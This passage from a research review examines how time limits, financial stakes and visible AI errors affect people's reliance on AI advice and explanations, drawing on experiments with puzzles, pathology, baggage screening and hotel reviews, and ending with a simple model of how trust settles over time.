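Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases. In the second round of the study, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to pick the clearly wrong option inside one explanation. Among participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% did not follow the instruction. Some may have read it but been unwilling to give a wrong answer, and the researchers concede that they hid it too well. It also appeared with an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had the least reason to read the explanation.

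Longer reading also didn't reliably help people judge the advice. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who read the text explanation and disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. They spent the most time and became easier to persuade, but they got barely better at telling good advice from bad. A deadline that kept them from reading the explanation might have done little harm.

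### How an explanation can create time pressure

A limit of 15 seconds is generous for one task and impossible for another, so a measure of time pressure has to include how long the task takes:

time pressure = (time required − time available) ÷ time required

Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello, in *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, compared three models of how people perceive time pressure: a ratio, a difference and a relative difference. The relative difference fitted people's ratings best. On this measure, 0.5 means half the necessary time is missing, and zero or below means the person has enough time. Participants rated how much pressure they would feel in tasks described to them, so the result concerns expected pressure and not performance against a clock.

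Explanations affect the formula's result through the time required. Suppose a person has 15 seconds in all, and needs 10 to look at a case and 4 to weigh a bare suggestion from the AI. Four seconds is close to the baseline in Spillner and colleagues' statistical model, so applying their multipliers to it gives a plausible time for each format.

| Shown with the AI's suggestion | Time to weigh the suggestion | Total time required | Time pressure with a 15-second limit |
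|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 s | 14 s | −0.07 |
| Highlighting | 7.6 s | 17.6 s | 0.15 |
| Bar chart | 12.8 s | 22.8 s | 0.34 |
| Text | 16 s | 26 s | 0.42 |

With a 15-second limit, a person who gets no explanation has a second to spare. Adding the text explanation leaves the person 42% short of the time needed. An employer would have to cut the limit to about 8 seconds to put the same pressure on someone without an explanation. Someone who spent the full 16 seconds reading the text would run out of time before looking at the case.

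Under a time limit, people skim or skip the explanation to save time. The system's designer may then believe that users are checking the AI's reasons when they have stopped reading them.

An explanation can also save time if it directs attention to the right place or saves the person from working something out. In an experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues (2024), participants who saw more of an automated aid's reasoning used its advice more accurately and reached correct decisions faster. A coloured patch on a knife could save a screener several seconds of searching, but a patch on a harmless object would waste time and might draw the screener's eyes away from the knife.

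### Puzzles against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on time limits and AI advice. Participants saw an alien's symptoms and a set of treatment rules, and had to prescribe one medicine. Choosing some medicines meant working through two rules. For instance, certain symptoms implied low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with other symptoms called for tranquilizers. Every fact participants needed was on the screen, so the task required no medical knowledge.

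The best medicine for each alien accounted for the most symptoms and earned one point. A second, acceptable medicine earned half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Each recommendation came with a short explanation naming the intermediate symptom that led to it. Participants could verify that symptom from the rules.

Swaroop and colleagues assigned participants to one of four groups. The first had no AI. The second saw the AI's recommendation and explanation with the puzzle, before answering. The third answered first, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer. The fourth got a random mixture of these three arrangements. To create time pressure, the researchers put two timers on the screen. One counted down the whole session. The other counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien, turned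 orange with ten seconds left, turned red at zero and then ran into negative numbers. Participants could keep working after the second timer reached zero.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without timers. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong or merely acceptable recommendations that participants adopted. When advice came first, overreliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

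Alternating between timed and untimed shifts turned out to be a problem. People who began without timers worked faster in their later untimed shift, after they had experienced the timers, than in their first. They had learned to hurry and kept doing so, though practice may account for part of the difference, because people usually get faster at puzzles and the experiment had no group that never saw a timer. When an experiment puts the same person under both conditions, habits from the timed part may carry over into the untimed part. If they do, the comparison will understate the effect of the time limit.

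For the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues therefore gave each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with timers throughout or with none.

| Arrangement | Time per puzzle, no timers → timers | Overreliance, no timers → timers | Accuracy, no timers → timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 s → 44 s | – | 66% → 51% |
| Advice before answering | 76 s → 41 s | 41% → 59% | 77% → 74% |
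| Advice after a first answer | 79 s → 55 s | 36% → 44% | 79% → 76% |
| Mixture | 76 s → 54 s | 50% → 44% | 73% → 73% |

When the advice came first, overreliance rose by 18 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. When people had to answer first, the rise was smaller and less certain. Answering first seems to have given some protection, but it also increased the time people took per puzzle under the timers from 41 to 55 seconds.

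The extra overreliance lowered accuracy surprisingly little. Forty of every hundred recommendations were not the best, so an increase of 18 percentage points means that people adopted about seven more of them per hundred puzzles, and some of those still earned half a point. People also worked much faster with timers. At the average speeds in the table, a participant with advice first would finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without timers, earning roughly 12 points, and 29 with them, earning roughly 22. By that count, relying more on the AI was worthwhile. It would be harder to justify in an emergency department, where a wrong prescription does much more harm than a missed point.

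Time limits lowered accuracy most among people without AI, by 15 percentage points. The AI's advice reduced the effect of hurrying, even though people used it less critically. This is consistent with the idea that people's reliance on AI depends on the effort needed to check it. Hurried people working alone scored 51% and the AI scored 70%, so people with no time to check a recommendation did better by following it than by guessing.

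People also differed a good deal in how much they overrelied on the AI, and those who adopted more bad recommendations in the first half of the session tended to adopt more in the second half, with or without timers. Swaroop and colleagues split participants at the midpoint into heavier and lighter overreliers. The lighter ones generally beat both the AI alone and people without AI, while the heavier ones did not. In an exploratory analysis of the mixture group, heavier overreliers under time pressure got 55% of hard puzzles right when they saw the advice first, and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. If that result holds up, a system could delay its advice only for people who tend to copy it.

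These results don't isolate the effect of the explanation, because participants always saw the recommendation and its reason together. The reason may have helped them catch bad advice, made bad advice more convincing or had no effect. Swaroop and colleagues ask whether a recommendation alone would produce similar results. Their explanation was also unusually short and easy to verify, so even if it helped, a paragraph of prose or a saliency map might not.

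### Whether the explanation itself helps under a deadline

To find out how a time limit affects the use of explanations, an experimenter has to vary the explanation and the time limit separately. Tatasciore and Loft did this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants chose the best uninhabited vehicle for each mission by accepting or rejecting an automated aid's advice. They had either 25 or 12 seconds per decision, and the aid displayed either less or more of its reasoning.

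The shorter limit of 12 seconds made Tatasciore and Loft's participants use the aid's advice less accurately and report a higher workload. Greater transparency made them use the advice more accurately, trust the aid more and rate it as more usable, but it did not reduce the harm done by the shorter limit. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, add that the participants detected fewer of the aid's errors under the shorter limit.

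To illustrate the pattern with invented numbers, suppose people with little transparency make the right decision 80% of the time in 25 seconds and 70% in 12. If transparency adds five percentage points at both speeds, the figures become 85% and 75%. The explanation helps at either speed, but hurrying still lowers accuracy by ten points. If transparency protected people against time pressure, the figures would look more like 85% and 82%.

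This suggests that a person with 12 seconds can still benefit from an explanation, but it gives less support to the argument that explanations make hurried decisions safe. A system with a good explanation and a 12-second limit may perform no better than one with a poor explanation and a 25-second limit, and in the invented example it performs worse. An organisation that wants fewer errors might do better to give its staff more time, if it can.

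Twelve seconds is also three times as long as the screener has. At four seconds, the benefit of transparency might disappear because the person would not have time to take in the display. Tatasciore and Loft tested only two time limits, which is too few to establish how short the limit must be before the benefit disappears.

That limit probably varies from person to person. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) suggests that people's ability to process and use such information depends on how well they control their attention. Alami, in *Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments*, found that people used explainable AI less well when their workload was high or the task had low priority. So a screener may have too little attention for the coloured patch even without a strict deadline, for example while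 answering a colleague's question. Alami also found that training reduced blind reliance on the AI's recommendations, perhaps because practice makes checking quicker.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Unlike puzzle-solvers recruited online, pathologists have a professional routine to fall back on. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 participants, nearly all practising pathologists and most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images with and without an AI. Half of the images in each session had a 10-second limit, with a countdown beside the picture. In the AI session, participants saw the AI's estimate, marks on the cells it had detected, and prototypes that illustrated its reasoning.

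Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1:

reliance = distance from the unaided estimate to the final one ÷ (that distance + distance from the final estimate to the AI's)

If a pathologist estimates 20% alone, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 40%, the value is 20 ÷ (20 + 20) = 0.5. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase.

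Some of the measured increase in reliance may come from inconsistent answers rather than the AI's influence. The unaided and final estimates came from sessions two weeks apart, and a hurried pathologist is probably less consistent. That would put the two estimates further apart even if the AI had no influence, and the formula would count the distance as movement caused by advice. This is a real possibility because the countdown did make unaided estimates worse, raising their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. A comparison with pathologists who worked without AI in both sessions would show how much of the increase is due to inconsistency.

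A direct DNA sequencing test needs at least 25% tumour cells. In some assessments, the pathologist's unaided estimate was on the correct side of this threshold, but the AI's estimate and the pathologist's final estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it. However, the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it.

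Errors of this kind were no more frequent under time pressure, but they were larger. With only 19 cases in each condition, a few images could have produced the difference, and Rosbach and colleagues ran no significance test on it. Whether a larger error matters depends on the minimum percentage of tumour cells that a test requires. If a specimen contains 15% tumour cells and the test's threshold is between 15% and 30%, estimates of 30% and 60% would both lead a laboratory to run a test that the specimen is unsuitable for. If the threshold is 40%, only the 60% estimate would.

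The AI was still useful overall. With its help, pathologists were off by 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. The countdown therefore added half a point to their error, compared with 1.7 points when they worked alone. That difference could be due to chance, but like the alien puzzle results, it suggests that people in a hurry rely on the AI a little more and that, on average, this doesn't hurt them. As in the puzzles, the advice always came with an explanation, so the effect of the explanation itself remains unknown.

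### Why a time limit sometimes reduces reliance

Other experiments do not show hurried people relying on the AI. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated two periods that most researchers treat as one. Participants had a limited time to study a problem and give a first answer, then a limited time to consider the AI's suggestion and give a final one. The problems involved either spatial reasoning or estimating the number of objects.

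Cao and colleagues found that participants followed the AI more often when they had longer for the final decision. The effect of shortening the first stage depended on the task. Participants also tended to stick to their first answers.

The effort of checking the AI's advice can explain both results. When the advice is on the screen from the start, copying it is quickest. A person who has already given an answer can finish sooner by keeping it, because changing it means weighing the suggestion against their own reasoning. A deadline pushes people towards the quicker option, so they rely on the AI more in the first arrangement and less in the second.

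Anchoring is a similar account, but it doesn't assume that people weigh effort against benefit. People tend to start from the first answer they encounter, whether the AI's or their own, and adjust away from it. They may stop adjusting early when they are short of time. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Charvi Rastogi and others in which people given more time moved further from the AI's prediction and closer to their own knowledge.

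The two explanations make different predictions for good and poor AIs. If people weigh the trade-offs, even roughly, a deadline should push them towards a good AI more than a poor one, whereas an anchor should pull them towards the AI's answer whatever its quality. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists moved towards the AI's estimates even when these were inaccurate, but less strongly than when they were accurate, which fits a mixture of the two explanations.

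According to Salatino and colleagues, participants in a 2022 baggage experiment by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image and agreed with many of a decision aid's incorrect recommendations. Rosbach and colleagues, however, cite the same experiment as evidence that time pressure can reduce reliance. These descriptions could both be true, since people can accept wrong advice on some bags and reject correct advice on others. People working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

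The baggage experiment's clearest results concern accuracy and depended on when the advice appeared. The shorter limit lowered performance with or without the aid when participants saw the advice before inspecting the bag, but only for people working without an aid when the advice came afterwards. Late advice therefore seems to have helped hurried people. This need not contradict Cao and colleagues, because the limit in the baggage experiment applied to the inspection. Participants had little time to form their own judgement but may still have had enough to consider the advice. A limit on considering the advice might have had the opposite effect.

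The accuracy of the aid also matters. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices had either 5 or 10 seconds to check each bag. On half of the bags, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether there was a gun or a knife, but not where. The shorter limit reduced correct decisions from 90.4% to 83.7%, but there was no sign that it made people depend more on the aid. Participants were right on 88.3% of bags without the aid and 86.3% with it, so they had little reason to defer to it.

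In earlier experiments by Stephen Rice and others, extreme time pressure did make people depend more on an aid. Rieger and colleagues point out that those experiments used much tighter limits and highly reliable aids. People have to go by the aid when they barely have time to see the picture, but with five seconds they can still search it themselves. Haduong and Smith tested time limits with several kinds of explanation and found that some combinations improved people's use of advice and others worsened it.

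How a study treats unanswered cases when time runs out can also affect the result. The 2021 baggage experiment counted a bag with no response as safe. The time limit increased missed weapons more than false alarms, and some of those misses may have been bags that people had not answered in time. If unanswered bags had gone to a manual search, the same hesitation would have produced false alarms. In the alien puzzles, the timer could run below zero with no direct penalty, so people never had to submit an answer they had not finished working out.

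Researchers sometimes infer reliance from what people feel. Salatino and colleagues had 36 military cadets and officers decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with 15 or 4 seconds per decision and with or without an AI's recommendation. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility at 73.3 with the longer limit and 70.8 with the shorter one. The researchers regard this as support for the idea that time pressure leads to overreliance. But the difference is small, the time limit had no detectable effect on how often people attacked, and the researchers did not report how often people followed wrong recommendations. People may also feel less responsible for a decision simply because they had to rush it.

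For a baggage screener, when the AI's advice appears may matter as much as how many seconds the screener has. If the verdict and the coloured patch explaining it appear with the X-ray image, a screener with four seconds can copy the verdict without examining the patch or the bag. If the software shows them only after the screener has pressed a key, it is easier to keep that first answer, and the screener may not change it even when the software correctly warns of a knife.

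## Whether higher stakes make people check the AI more carefully

An explanation can only help people who look at it. The evidence is mixed on whether people look more carefully when the stakes are higher, partly because researchers use "high stakes" to mean three different things. It is natural to expect more care from a screener, who may endanger everyone on an aircraft by letting a knife through, than from someone who judges hotel reviews for a few dollars.

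Some researchers raise the stakes by giving participants a serious scenario, for example that they are judging a medical scan rather than a recipe. Others deduct money for participants' mistakes, usually from a bonus. Real responsibility for others, such as a doctor has for a patient, is much harder to create in an experiment.

### How stakes could affect a decision

Higher stakes make checking more valuable. According to the cost-of-checking account, people examine an explanation if they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. Suppose checking prevents eight errors per hundred bags checked. Each check then saves the screener an average of 0.8 cents if an error costs them 10 cents, and 80 cents if an error costs them $10.

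Higher stakes can also make people more cautious without making them check the AI more carefully. If missing a prohibited item is 99 times as bad as searching a harmless bag, a screener should search any bag with more than a 1% chance of holding a prohibited item. A screener who follows that rule will overrule many of the software's "clear" verdicts, right and wrong alike, and will hardly ever overrule a warning. The screener will therefore accept fewer of the software's misses and more of its false alarms, even without studying the coloured patch any longer.

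Fear of blame may lead screeners to follow advice they doubt, because they can point to the software if the advice was wrong but have no such excuse if they wrongly overrule it. It may also make them check the advice if they expect a supervisor to ask for their reasons.

A fictional scenario with serious consequences gives participants no practical reason to check the AI, because nothing happens if they are wrong, but it may change how they feel they ought to behave. A penalty for mistakes gives them a practical reason, though their mistakes hurt nobody else and they don't have to answer for them. When participants are responsible for other people, their mistakes can also harm those people, and they can be blamed for it.

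### What a grave story changes

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) varied the scenario but kept the money the same. Students in Germany played a businessperson who had to choose whether an algorithm or human experts would carry out a service. Each student read about one of six services, three of them grave (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files) and three trivial (matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather).

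In every story, the algorithm had a 70% chance of success and the experts had 60%. Students received €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded, so they could expect €4.80 with the algorithm and €4.40 with the experts. They turned down the algorithm more often when the story was more serious, which lowered their chance of success. They were warier of the algorithm but couldn't check it, because the success rates were all they knew about its performance.

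Explanations might reduce that wariness. In *What's at Stake?*, Melsión, Stower and colleagues (2023) showed each of 335 people one of 12 short stories about a robot. The stories differed in setting (healthcare or industry), stakes (high or low) and the explanation the robot gave (none, feature-based or counterfactual). Participants then rated how well they understood the robot and how much they trusted it.

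Without an explanation, people in the high-stakes stories reported less understanding and less trust in the robot's performance than people in the low-stakes stories. Both kinds of explanation raised these ratings, but only in the high-stakes stories. Neither kind raised moral trust.

Melsión and colleagues suggest that explanations can be used to calibrate people's perceptions of a robot when the stakes are high. But calibration means matching trust to the robot's actual reliability, and the robot in their story has no record of right and wrong answers to compare people's ratings with. The story also gives people no advice to accept or reject, so it cannot show whether they would study an explanation or use it to catch a mistake.

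### Losing money for mistakes

Haduong and Smith tested penalties, a time limit and explanations in one experiment. They asked 302 crowd workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final answer. The AI was wrong on half of the 24 reviews. Participants learned the right answers to two practice reviews but got no feedback after that.

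Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules, in random order. Under the bonus rule, participants earned 50 cents for a correct answer. Under the loss rule, they also lost 80 cents for a wrong answer. Under the time rule, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. The type of explanation stayed the same for each person, with 99 people seeing none, 102 seeing highlighted words and 101 seeing written reasons.

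A simple text classifier produced the verdicts, and ChatGPT wrote the reasons without access to the classifier's workings. The results for this group therefore concern plausible arguments for a verdict. A faithful account of how the classifier reached its verdict may affect people differently.

The table compares the loss and time rules with the bonus rule for each type of explanation. RAIR falls when people accept fewer of the AI's corrections, and RSR falls when they give up more of their own right answers.

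| Explanation | Effect of the loss rule | Effect of the time rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | RAIR about the same, RSR down 6% | RAIR about the same, RSR down |
| Highlighted words | RAIR up, RSR about the same | RAIR and RSR down |
| Written reasons | RAIR down 5%, RSR down 8% | RAIR and RSR down, the clearest falls |

The only statistically significant changes were with written reasons, where RSR fell under the loss rule and both measures fell under the time rule. Written reasons had improved both measures under the bonus rule compared with no explanation, but pressure cancelled that benefit.

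The smaller changes may be noise. Under each rule, a participant saw four correct AI verdicts and four wrong ones. Participants' first answers were right only about half the time, so RAIR and RSR each depended on about two decisions per person, or roughly 200 per group. A change of five percentage points could easily be chance. Highlighting also lowered RAIR under the bonus rule, but Schemmer and colleagues found that it raised RAIR in almost the same task.

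The loss rule made people spend 40% longer on their first answer but only 10% longer considering the AI's advice. They seem to have taken the extra care mainly while reading the review, before the AI's verdict and explanation appeared.

That care did not make them noticeably more accurate. Final accuracy was 55% under both the bonus rule and the loss rule, and 52% under the time rule. These figures are doubtful, though, because Haduong and Smith list the same accuracies for all three explanation groups, which contradicts their report that written reasons raised accuracy significantly.

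Under the time rule, participants had 30 seconds for each review but used only about 20, compared with about 30 under the bonus rule. Haduong and Smith believe that anxiety made them rush and rely more on the AI, and one participant reported doing so. But RAIR fell with both kinds of explanation, whereas it would have risen if participants had simply followed the AI more often, because they would have accepted more of its corrections. Participants apparently got worse at telling good advice from bad.

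An 80-cent loss was also unlikely to improve accuracy, because participants' first answers were hardly better than guesses. A trained screener, by contrast, has a better chance of seeing something useful by looking harder at a bag. Under the loss rule, participants had to be right on about 62% of reviews (0.80 ÷ 1.30) to avoid losing money. At 55%, they could expect to lose about 70 cents over eight reviews. Haduong and Smith also guaranteed everyone at least $20 an hour, which limited how much participants could lose by doing badly.

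Penalties had a clearer effect when people could decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

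In one of those experiments, a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question.

| | No AI, no penalty | No AI, penalty | AI available, no penalty | AI available, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

With money at stake, participants also asked for the AI's advice less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Even so, they did much worse than people who had no AI. At the rates in the table, a person with the AI would lose about 6 cents per question under the payment rule, and a person without it about half a cent.

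The improvement does not show that the penalty made people check the advice. When an AI is nearly always wrong, people do better by ignoring it more often, whether or not they examine its answers. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked for the answers elsewhere. The AI also gave no explanations designed to help people judge its answers.

A larger penalty does not always change behaviour. In the mushroom experiment by Abbaspour Onari and colleagues, a correct decision earned 15 points, while a mistake cost some participants 10 points and others 25. At the average accuracies, with the smaller penalty, handing a decision to the AI was worth about 6 points more than deciding alone, and with the larger one, about 10 points more. The larger penalty should therefore have led people to hand over more decisions, but it made no significant difference. The points could raise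 or lower a participant's final pay by up to £2, and the 13 highest scorers got another £1. These sums may have been too small to matter. The experiment also does not show whether a penalty makes people study explanations, because explanations appeared only during training.

### Paying to check, and choosing what to see

The most direct evidence on checking comes from *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, the vehicle experiment in which participants could pay to verify a decision aid's advice with a calculator. This let Shayne Loft and colleagues count how often people checked. Mistakes cost participants more money on high-risk missions than on low-risk ones.

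On high-risk missions, participants used the calculator more often, rejected more of the aid's wrong advice and reported a higher workload. As the cost-of-checking account predicts, they made more effort when a mistake would have worse consequences for them.

Showing more of the aid's reasoning reduced use of the calculator and removed the extra time people otherwise spent on high-risk decisions. Participants finished sooner, which could be an advantage. But if they read the display instead of checking the advice, they would be more likely to miss a serious mistake that the display didn't reveal.

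In a later experiment with a similar task, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025, *Adaptable Automation Transparency*) let people decide how much of the aid's reasoning to see. The researchers expected people to ask for the extra information more often when the risk was high, and expected those who asked to process it more thoroughly.

In the first of two experiments, 73 students each completed 150 missions with an aid that was right 80% of the time. A label showed whether each mission was low or high risk, and mistakes on high-risk missions took more off a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. On 50 of the missions, participants had six seconds to look over the problem, rated its difficulty and then chose the simple or the detailed display. They then had up to 24 seconds to decide. The detailed display included graphs of how the aid had calculated each vehicle's scores. If the aid had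 overlooked a relevant factor, such as rain, the symbol for that factor was missing from the graph.

People asked for the detailed display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a difference that could be chance. A large effect is unlikely, since a rough 95% confidence interval puts the increase at no more than about seven percentage points. Twelve of the 73 participants never asked for the detailed display. Risk also had no detectable effect on how often people rejected wrong advice or how long they took.

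Perceived difficulty, by contrast, had a clear effect. On a ten-point scale, people gave an average difficulty rating of 5.5 to the missions on which they asked for more detail and 3.9 to the others. The value of a check depends on how likely a mistake is and how serious it would be. Participants seem to have responded to the likelihood of a mistake and largely ignored its seriousness.

Tatasciore and colleagues doubt that the penalty was too weak, because Loft's team had used the same method and found an effect. But the two experiments measured different kinds of checking. A calculator lets a person test the advice independently, whereas a detailed display shows the aid's own reasoning, which the person still has to compare with the facts of the mission. Someone worried about a serious mistake might reasonably prefer the calculator.

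People did not make better decisions when they chose the display than when it was fixed in advance, either in this experiment or in a second one with 88 students and no variation in risk. Tatasciore and colleagues then combined six experiments on the vehicle task. On average, the detailed display made people better at accepting correct advice, which improved their decisions overall. It also made them more inclined to agree with the aid, and it did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice, which matters most in high-stakes work.

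### When an explanation shifts responsibility to the AI

Explanations might even weaken that protection by making people feel that the AI shares responsibility for the decision. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 200 people who judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half saw which features had influenced the AI's verdict. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of the data so that it was wrong half the time. Participants got no feedback. Afterwards, they rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

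On average, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one on 1.0 of the 12 cars, and from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one on 0.6, so the advice made their answers slightly less accurate overall.

Matschak and colleagues used a statistical model to separate three ways in which perceived transparency might be linked to adopting wrong answers.

| Link between perceived transparency and wrong adoptions | Estimate |
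|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through giving the AI more responsibility | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent adopted fewer wrong answers. This direct link fits *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), which provides evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance even when nothing forces people to think about them. But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible. Both tendencies were associated with adopting more wrong answers, and together these associations outweighed the direct link.

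The model cannot establish that transparency caused these changes. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned who saw explanations, but they only measured perceived transparency, trust and responsibility, and did so after the task. A person who had followed the AI on several cars might later call it competent and responsible to justify that choice. The correlation between seeing explanations and adopting wrong answers was only 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people. The experiment therefore suggests a plausible way explanations could backfire, but it doesn't show that these explanations made decisions worse.

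Matschak and colleagues also describe the task as low-stakes. They cite accountability research in which people process information more carefully when they expect to have to justify a judgement. A screener who expects an inquiry after a serious mistake might leave less of the responsibility to the AI than someone pricing cars online, and so check its advice more carefully. But an explanation would also give the screener a defence ("the coloured patch looked convincing"), so the screener might check less.

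### Whether paid penalties can stand in for real consequences

Penalties can reproduce one part of real stakes, the incentive to check. Loft's results suggest that even modest sums can be enough if people have a useful way to check and can improve their answers by doing so. In the hotel-review experiment, people couldn't improve their answers by checking, so the penalty's weak effect is little evidence of how a penalty would affect people with relevant skills.

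Most of these penalties do not reproduce the caution that real work requires, because they are the same for every mistake. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues deducted the same number of points for calling a poisonous mushroom edible as for calling an edible one poisonous. Researchers could penalize the dangerous mistake much more heavily, which would give participants a reason to take more care to avoid it, even if the amounts were small.

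Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka and others as evidence that people rely less on automated aids when they are accountable for accuracy. However, Haduong and Smith cite a survey of managers by Lior Gazit and others, in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and made reliance on AI less appropriate. The survey is weaker evidence than observed behaviour because the managers only described what they would do. Together, the findings suggest that the effect of responsibility depends on what people expect to be blamed for. People have a reason to check the AI if they must answer for accuracy, but a reason to follow it if they expect criticism for overruling it. A bonus that depends only on the right answer is a poor substitute for blame because it can reproduce the pressure to check but not the pressure to follow.

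A penalty in an experiment can motivate people at least as much as the consequences of mistakes at work. Participants know that every mistake will cost them money, whereas baggage screeners rarely learn what they missed. The certainty of losing 80 cents for a mistake may do more to encourage people to check an ordinary bag than the risk of a disaster they have never seen happen.

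## How visible errors change trust, and whether explanations slow its fall

An AI's mistake can lower a person's trust only if the person notices it, and the loss of trust may not change what the person does next. Experiments can find a large effect on one of these stages (noticing, trust or behavior) and none on another, so their results depend on which one the researchers measured.

### Noticing an error

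A screener who searches a flagged bag and finds an umbrella knows the software was wrong, but rarely hears about a knife the software missed. People therefore notice only some of the AI's mistakes. They can also see mistakes where there are none. A screener who misreads an image may take a correct warning for a false alarm and lose trust in the software.

People who get little feedback about an AI's performance fall back on rules of thumb, which can lead them to rely on it too much or too little. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which examines how people revise their beliefs about an AI, cites work by Lu and Yin on this point.

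Feedback can raise trust even though it exposes the AI's errors. In an exploratory analysis, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that seeing the outcome of one prediction generally made people follow the AI more on the next, except when following it had just made their own answer worse.

An explanation can also expose more of the AI's mistakes, which may lower trust. If the coloured patch sits on a luggage strap, for example, the screener may realise that the warning is wrong before anyone opens the bag. A questionnaire would record the lower trust as a loss, even though the screener was making better decisions.

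### Algorithm aversion

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the alternative. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency and tested it in five experiments.

In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. In a practice stage, one group saw the model's predictions for 15 students beside the true results. A second group made their own predictions and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

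People who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not, although using it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Seeing their own results did not put people off their own forecasts in the same way. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, people avoided the model even after watching it beat the human forecaster, including one in which the model's errors were about half the size of people's.

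The admissions model missed its target most of the time, although the term "algorithm aversion" may suggest an overreaction to an occasional slip. Its earnings of $1.78 mean that fewer than two of its ten forecasts came within five percentiles. Confidence in the model was about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen it perform and about 2.6 among those who had. The difference is reasonable, since the researchers had described the model as sophisticated and people who saw it perform could see how often it missed.

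People who had seen both sets of forecasts were about as confident in the model (2.63) as in themselves (2.66). When people were equally confident in both, most chose the human forecaster. They had correctly noticed that the model was often wrong, but gave too little weight to their own larger errors.

Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments also gave participants an all-or-nothing choice about using the algorithm. According to a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts. A baggage screener can overrule the software on any bag, so a few false alarms may not make the screener ignore it altogether. Participants in the earlier experiments saw no reasons for the model's individual forecasts, so the results do not show whether explanations would have kept people from abandoning it.

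### A simple rule for trust over time

Failures generally lower trust more than successes raise it. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found this pattern with a robot. *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Alhaji and others in which trust rose gradually while the robot worked well and fell more sharply after each mistake.

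A simple rule can illustrate what this imbalance does over many decisions. Let T be trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

After a success: new T = T + a(1 − T)

After a failure: new T = T − bT

The constants a and b set how strongly a person reacts to successes and failures. If the AI errs at a rate p, trust settles around the level at which the average rise equals the average fall:

(1 − p)a(1 − T) = pbT, so T = (1 − p)a ÷ ((1 − p)a + pb)

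The table uses invented values, a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, for a person who reacts three times as strongly to failures.

| Error rate | How often the AI is right | Level at which trust settles |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.75 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.44 |

At a 5% error rate, a single mistake lowers trust from 0.86 to 0.60, and about ten correct verdicts in a row restore it. At a 30% error rate, the next mistake usually comes long before trust recovers.

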